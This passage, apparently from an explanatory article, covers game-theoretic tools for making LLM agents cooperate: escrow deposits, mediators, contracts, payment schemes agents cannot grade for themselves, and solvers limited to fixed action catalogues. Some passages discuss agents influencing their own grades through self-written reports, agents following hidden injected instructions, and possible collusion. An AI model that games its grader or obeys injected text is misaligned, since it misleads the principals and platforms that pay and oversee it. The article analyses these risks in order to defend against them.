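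Albayaydh and Zhao also tried a task in which three agents had to agree who would do which of five jobs, each knowing only its own costs. All three had to accept the same assignment within six rounds. The researchers ran 24 attempts before they ran out of computing quota, and one succeeded, with an efficiency of 52%. The planned comparison would have been meaningless even with more quota, because their code gave every condition the same strict message format. Still, the failures suggest that a strict format is not enough to get three small models to agree.

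### A deposit that makes cooperation worthwhile

A program that controls money can change what agents gain from each move. For example, suppose two agents can each share some data or withhold it. Sharing costs an agent 1 cent and is worth 2 cents to the other. The table shows one agent's payoff, with numbers from a prisoner's dilemma in *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

| | Other agent shares | Other agent withholds |
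|---|---|---|
| Agent shares | 2 | 0 |
| Agent withholds | 3 | 1 |

Withholding pays 1 cent more whatever the other agent does, so both withhold and earn 1 instead of 2.

The agents can also use an escrow tool, a program that holds money until certain conditions are met. Each agent may deposit *d* cents. If only one does, the tool returns the money. If both do, the tool then checks which agents deliver the data. An agent that shares the data gets its deposit back, and an agent that withholds it forfeits its deposit to the other agent.

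| With both deposits lodged | Other agent shares | Other agent withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Agent shares | 2 | *d* |
| Agent withholds | 3 − *d* | 1 |

If both withhold, they swap deposits and earn 1 cent each. Sharing is a best response to sharing if 2 ≥ 3 − *d*, so any deposit of at least 1 cent makes mutual sharing an equilibrium. With a deposit above 1 cent, sharing is better whatever the other agent does.

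Paying the deposit is then also worthwhile. If the other agent pays one, doing the same raises an agent's payoff from 1 to 2. If the other doesn't, the agent gets its money back. But it is also an equilibrium for neither agent to pay a deposit, since one deposit alone has no effect.

A lone depositor must get a refund. Without one, an agent that alone deposited 1.5 cents would prefer to share and earn 0, while the other withheld and earned 3. Each agent would then wait for the other to deposit first, so they would face the same dilemma when deciding whether to deposit.

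The tool must also be able to tell sharing from withholding. If it detects a fraction *q* of the agents that withhold and wrongly penalizes a fraction *f* of those that share, the condition becomes 2 − *fd* ≥ 3 − *qd*, or

*d* ≥ 1/(*q* − *f*).

With *q* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.05, the deposit must be at least 1.33 cents. If the tool can't distinguish real data from junk, *q* equals *f* and no deposit is large enough.

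A deposit of 2 cents gives a stronger guarantee. If the tool judges correctly, an agent that shares ends up with 2 cents whatever the other agent does, even if the other has misread the rules or followed a hidden instruction. The guarantee doesn't require the other agent to have any preferences, stable or not.

### Mediators that act for the agents

A mediator can achieve cooperation without deposits if the agents let it act for them. Suppose its published program shares both agents' data if both delegate to it, and withholds the data of an agent that delegates alone. An agent whose partner has delegated earns 2 by delegating too, but at most 1 by acting for itself. If its partner hasn't delegated, it earns as much by delegating as by withholding. Neither agent has to trust the other, but both have to trust the program with their data.

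Tewolde and colleagues compared mediators with three other ways of supporting cooperation in four games played by models from 2025 and earlier. The agents proposed mediators or contracts, voted on the proposals and played under the winning proposal. A contract sets payments between agents that depend on their actions, as in the escrow example. The researchers also simulated a population in which models that earned more became more common.

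| Mechanism | Share of the gain from full cooperation | Share after better-earning models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repeated play with one partner | 59% | 99% |
| Changing partners with known records | 23% to 32% | Not calculated |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

*CoopEval* proves that each of these kinds of mechanism can support full cooperation in equilibrium. Where play repeats, this requires enough expected future rounds. The paper also notes that an equilibrium in which nobody cooperates remains under all of them. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect the large differences in the table.

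Some of those differences come from models that use a sound mechanism badly. GPT-4o reached only 24% with mediators. It sometimes recognized that delegating was its best move and then chose at random to "stay unpredictable". Contracts produced the largest total gain but divided it unevenly. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning gained 14% more than it would have under full cooperation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 56% of the full-cooperation amount, partly because it was too generous to models that didn't cooperate.

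A prompt can describe a mechanism to a model without enforcing it. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents models with 1,535 high-stakes scenarios, such as a choice between limiting and accelerating autonomous weapons, and tests five mechanisms by describing them in the prompts. Without a mechanism, both sides chose the best joint outcome 62% of the time across six models. Describing a trusted mediator that recommended actions raised this by 31 percentage points, but describing contracts raised it by only 3.

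Contracts raised the rate of mutual crashes from 6% to 38% in games of chicken, in which each side wants the other to swerve and the worst outcome is that neither does. Crashes rose because models that expected the other side to swerve often went straight. An enforced contract to swerve would have prevented those crashes, but these contracts existed only as text in a prompt. The mediator succeeded, but in a prisoner's dilemma, an agent advised to cooperate still earns more by defecting. Any improvement there therefore shows that models tend to follow such advice, not that the advice changed their incentives.

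### Mediating the choice of agent

Companies can need a mediator when they choose which agents to deploy, before those agents interact. Madmon and Tennenholtz's *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* treats this choice as a game in itself. In one of its hypothetical examples, two companies each choose a strong or a cheap model for bargaining, and the second can also add a tool that reports market prices.

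| What the companies deploy | First company's payoff | Second company's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap models, with the tool | 3.90 | 3.90 | 7.80 |
| Strong models, no tool | 3.91 | 4.23 | 8.14 |
| Cheap models, no tool | 4.62 | 3.85 | 8.47 |

The first row is the only equilibrium, although both companies would do better in the second row. If the platform bans the tool, they end up in the third row, which has the highest total in the example. The second company loses 0.05 and would presumably object. A fee of 0.06 for using the tool would have the same effect as the ban, because the second company gains only 0.05 from the tool when its rival uses a cheap model.

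In another of their examples, a mediator gets two companies to coordinate by promising a payment it never has to make. The companies must choose between free text and structured messages for their agents. The first earns 5 and the second 3 if both choose free text, and these payoffs swap if both choose structured messages. Each loses 2 if their choices differ. The mediator promises 8 to any company that chooses free text when the other doesn't. Free text is then the better choice for each company whatever the other does, so both choose it and the mediator pays nothing. This works only if the companies believe the promise, and an escrow tool holding the 8 would give them reason to believe it.

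### Payments that an agent can't grade for itself

An escrow program that pays for good work needs a grade that the paid agent can't influence. Della Penna proposes basing pay on evidence the agent didn't write, as part of a design called *settlement factorization*. Software first turns each agent's report into a standard record of claims and evidence. The platform may use this record to choose an agent and a plan, but not to grade the agent that wrote the report. A written explanation is based on the recorded decision and its sources, and can't change the payment.

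If the grader reads a summary that the paid agent wrote, the agent can influence its own grade even when separate model calls make the decision and assign the grade. To measure this influence, an operator can run the grader on a substitute report, drawn at random by a rule fixed in advance. Della Penna proves that any payment scheme can be compared with such a benchmark, and that the influence measured this way is at most twice what the best possible benchmark would show. The proof covers the whole payment process, including a language model used as the grader.

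Another theorem shows why a shared result can be a poor basis for pay. In a simplified version of Della Penna's example, 21 agents each test a tool and are right 70% of the time, and the platform follows the majority. If each agent's pay depends only on the majority's decision and whether it proves correct, an agent's report affects its pay only when the other 20 are evenly divided. That happens about 3% of the time, so honesty can raise an agent's expected pay by at most about 3% of the largest possible payment. If the platform instead pays each agent for matching the majority of the other 20, honesty raises expected pay by about 37% of the payment, provided that the others are honest.

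Random audits can make up for a grader that agents influence a little. In the earlier example, this influence was worth up to 1 cent to an agent. Suppose that without it, honesty would earn the agent only 0.6 cents more than lying. The platform can then restore honesty by using the independent grade in more than 1 − 0.6/1 = 40% of jobs, provided the agent can't predict or affect which jobs these are.

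These theorems require an existing grading method that would reward honesty if nobody could influence it. They don't rule out collusion among agents.

### Solvers and fixed lists of actions

A tool can also do the strategic reasoning itself. STRIDE, a framework published in 2024, gives a language model memory and specialized tools for calculations in problems such as bargaining. The model has to call the right tool with the right inputs but doesn't have to do the arithmetic.

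Bargaining against a deadline suits this approach well. Suppose two agents have three rounds to divide 100 cents, and the sum shrinks to a fraction *x* of its previous value after each rejection. Agent A makes the offers in rounds 1 and 3, and agent B makes the offer in round 2. With *x* = 0.8, 64 cents would remain in round 3, and A could keep them all. In round 2, B would have to offer A 64 of the remaining 80 cents and could keep 16. So A should offer B 16 cents in round 1 and keep 84. In general, A should offer B 100*x*(1 − *x*) cents. A solver finds this immediately, and the result is an equilibrium if both agents reason in the same way and know the same numbers.

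In *Stable Agentic Control*, Prinos, Brush and colleagues (2026) limit the model's freedom further. Their system helps security teams configure the software that monitors a company's computers for intrusions. Tools compute the best response in a Stackelberg game between defender and attacker, update beliefs from sensor data, and analyse maps of the routes an intruder could take. The language model picks its action from a finite catalogue, which the system's code enforces where the tools return their output.

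The guarantee rests on a *Lyapunov function*, which gives each state of a system a number that measures its distance from a desired state. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each round of defence halves this distance *V* and that an attacker can add at most 2:

*V*ₜ₊₁ ≤ ½*V*ₜ + 2.

If *V* starts at 20, it is at most 12 after one round, 8 after two and 6 after three, and this upper bound approaches 4. The attacker can keep disturbing the system but can't keep pushing it further away.

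According to its abstract, *Stable Agentic Control* uses a function of this kind to prove that the defender can steer the system, infer its state from sensor data, and keep the effect of a bounded attack bounded. Lean 4, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verified the argument with no step left unproved. Two further results extend the guarantee to any controller and any adversary that choose from the catalogues.

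The theorem is about a mathematical model of the network, the tools and the catalogues, not about how a language model reasons. This is its main strength, because the guarantee still holds if a hidden instruction changes the language model's goal, as long as the language model can only pick from the catalogue. But the guarantee would also hold for a much simpler program that picked from the same catalogue, so it isn't evidence that the language model defends the network well.

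Lean's check also can't show that the definitions match a real network. The theorem doesn't cover attacks missing from the catalogue, or bugs in software that nobody has verified against the definitions. The paper reports that the claims held "with margin" on 282 attack graphs from real enterprises, which is some evidence that the assumptions are realistic. Even if they are, a stable system may not be what the company wants. If *V* measures only exposure to attack, a defence that disconnects a hospital's computers at every alert could keep *V* low while doctors lose access to patient records.

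### Numbers that the code takes as given

Correct code can turn a small error in its inputs into a large loss. Suppose A's language model gives the bargaining solver *x* = 0.81 instead of 0.80, while B's solver has the right figure. A's solver recommends offering B 15.4 cents. B expects to get 16 cents by waiting, so it rejects the offer and the sum shrinks to 80 cents. B then offers A 64 cents, but A's solver predicts that 64.8 cents will remain in round 3, so A rejects the offer too. In the last round, A takes the remaining 64 cents and B gets nothing. Together, the agents lose 36 of the original 100 cents because of an error of one percentage point, although both solvers calculated correctly.

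A could avoid this by running the solver on a range of inputs. If *x* might be anywhere from 0.79 to 0.81, B could expect up to 16.6 cents from waiting, so A should offer 17 cents. The safer offer costs A's principal about 1 cent and avoids a breakdown that would cost it 20 cents.

The other tools depend on their inputs in the same way. An escrow program can return every deposit correctly even after an agent shares data its principal wanted to keep private. A mediator can carry out exactly the exchange two agents delegated to it, even if one misunderstood what its principal needed.

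Principals can reduce the risk by entering important numbers in a form that goes straight to the tool, so that neither the model nor text it reads can change them. This works for a budget or a deadline, but less well for "a good courier at a fair price", because someone still has to decide how much an hour's delay is worth. If the model decides, the solver will find the best strategy for the model's estimate, even if the principal would disagree with that estimate.
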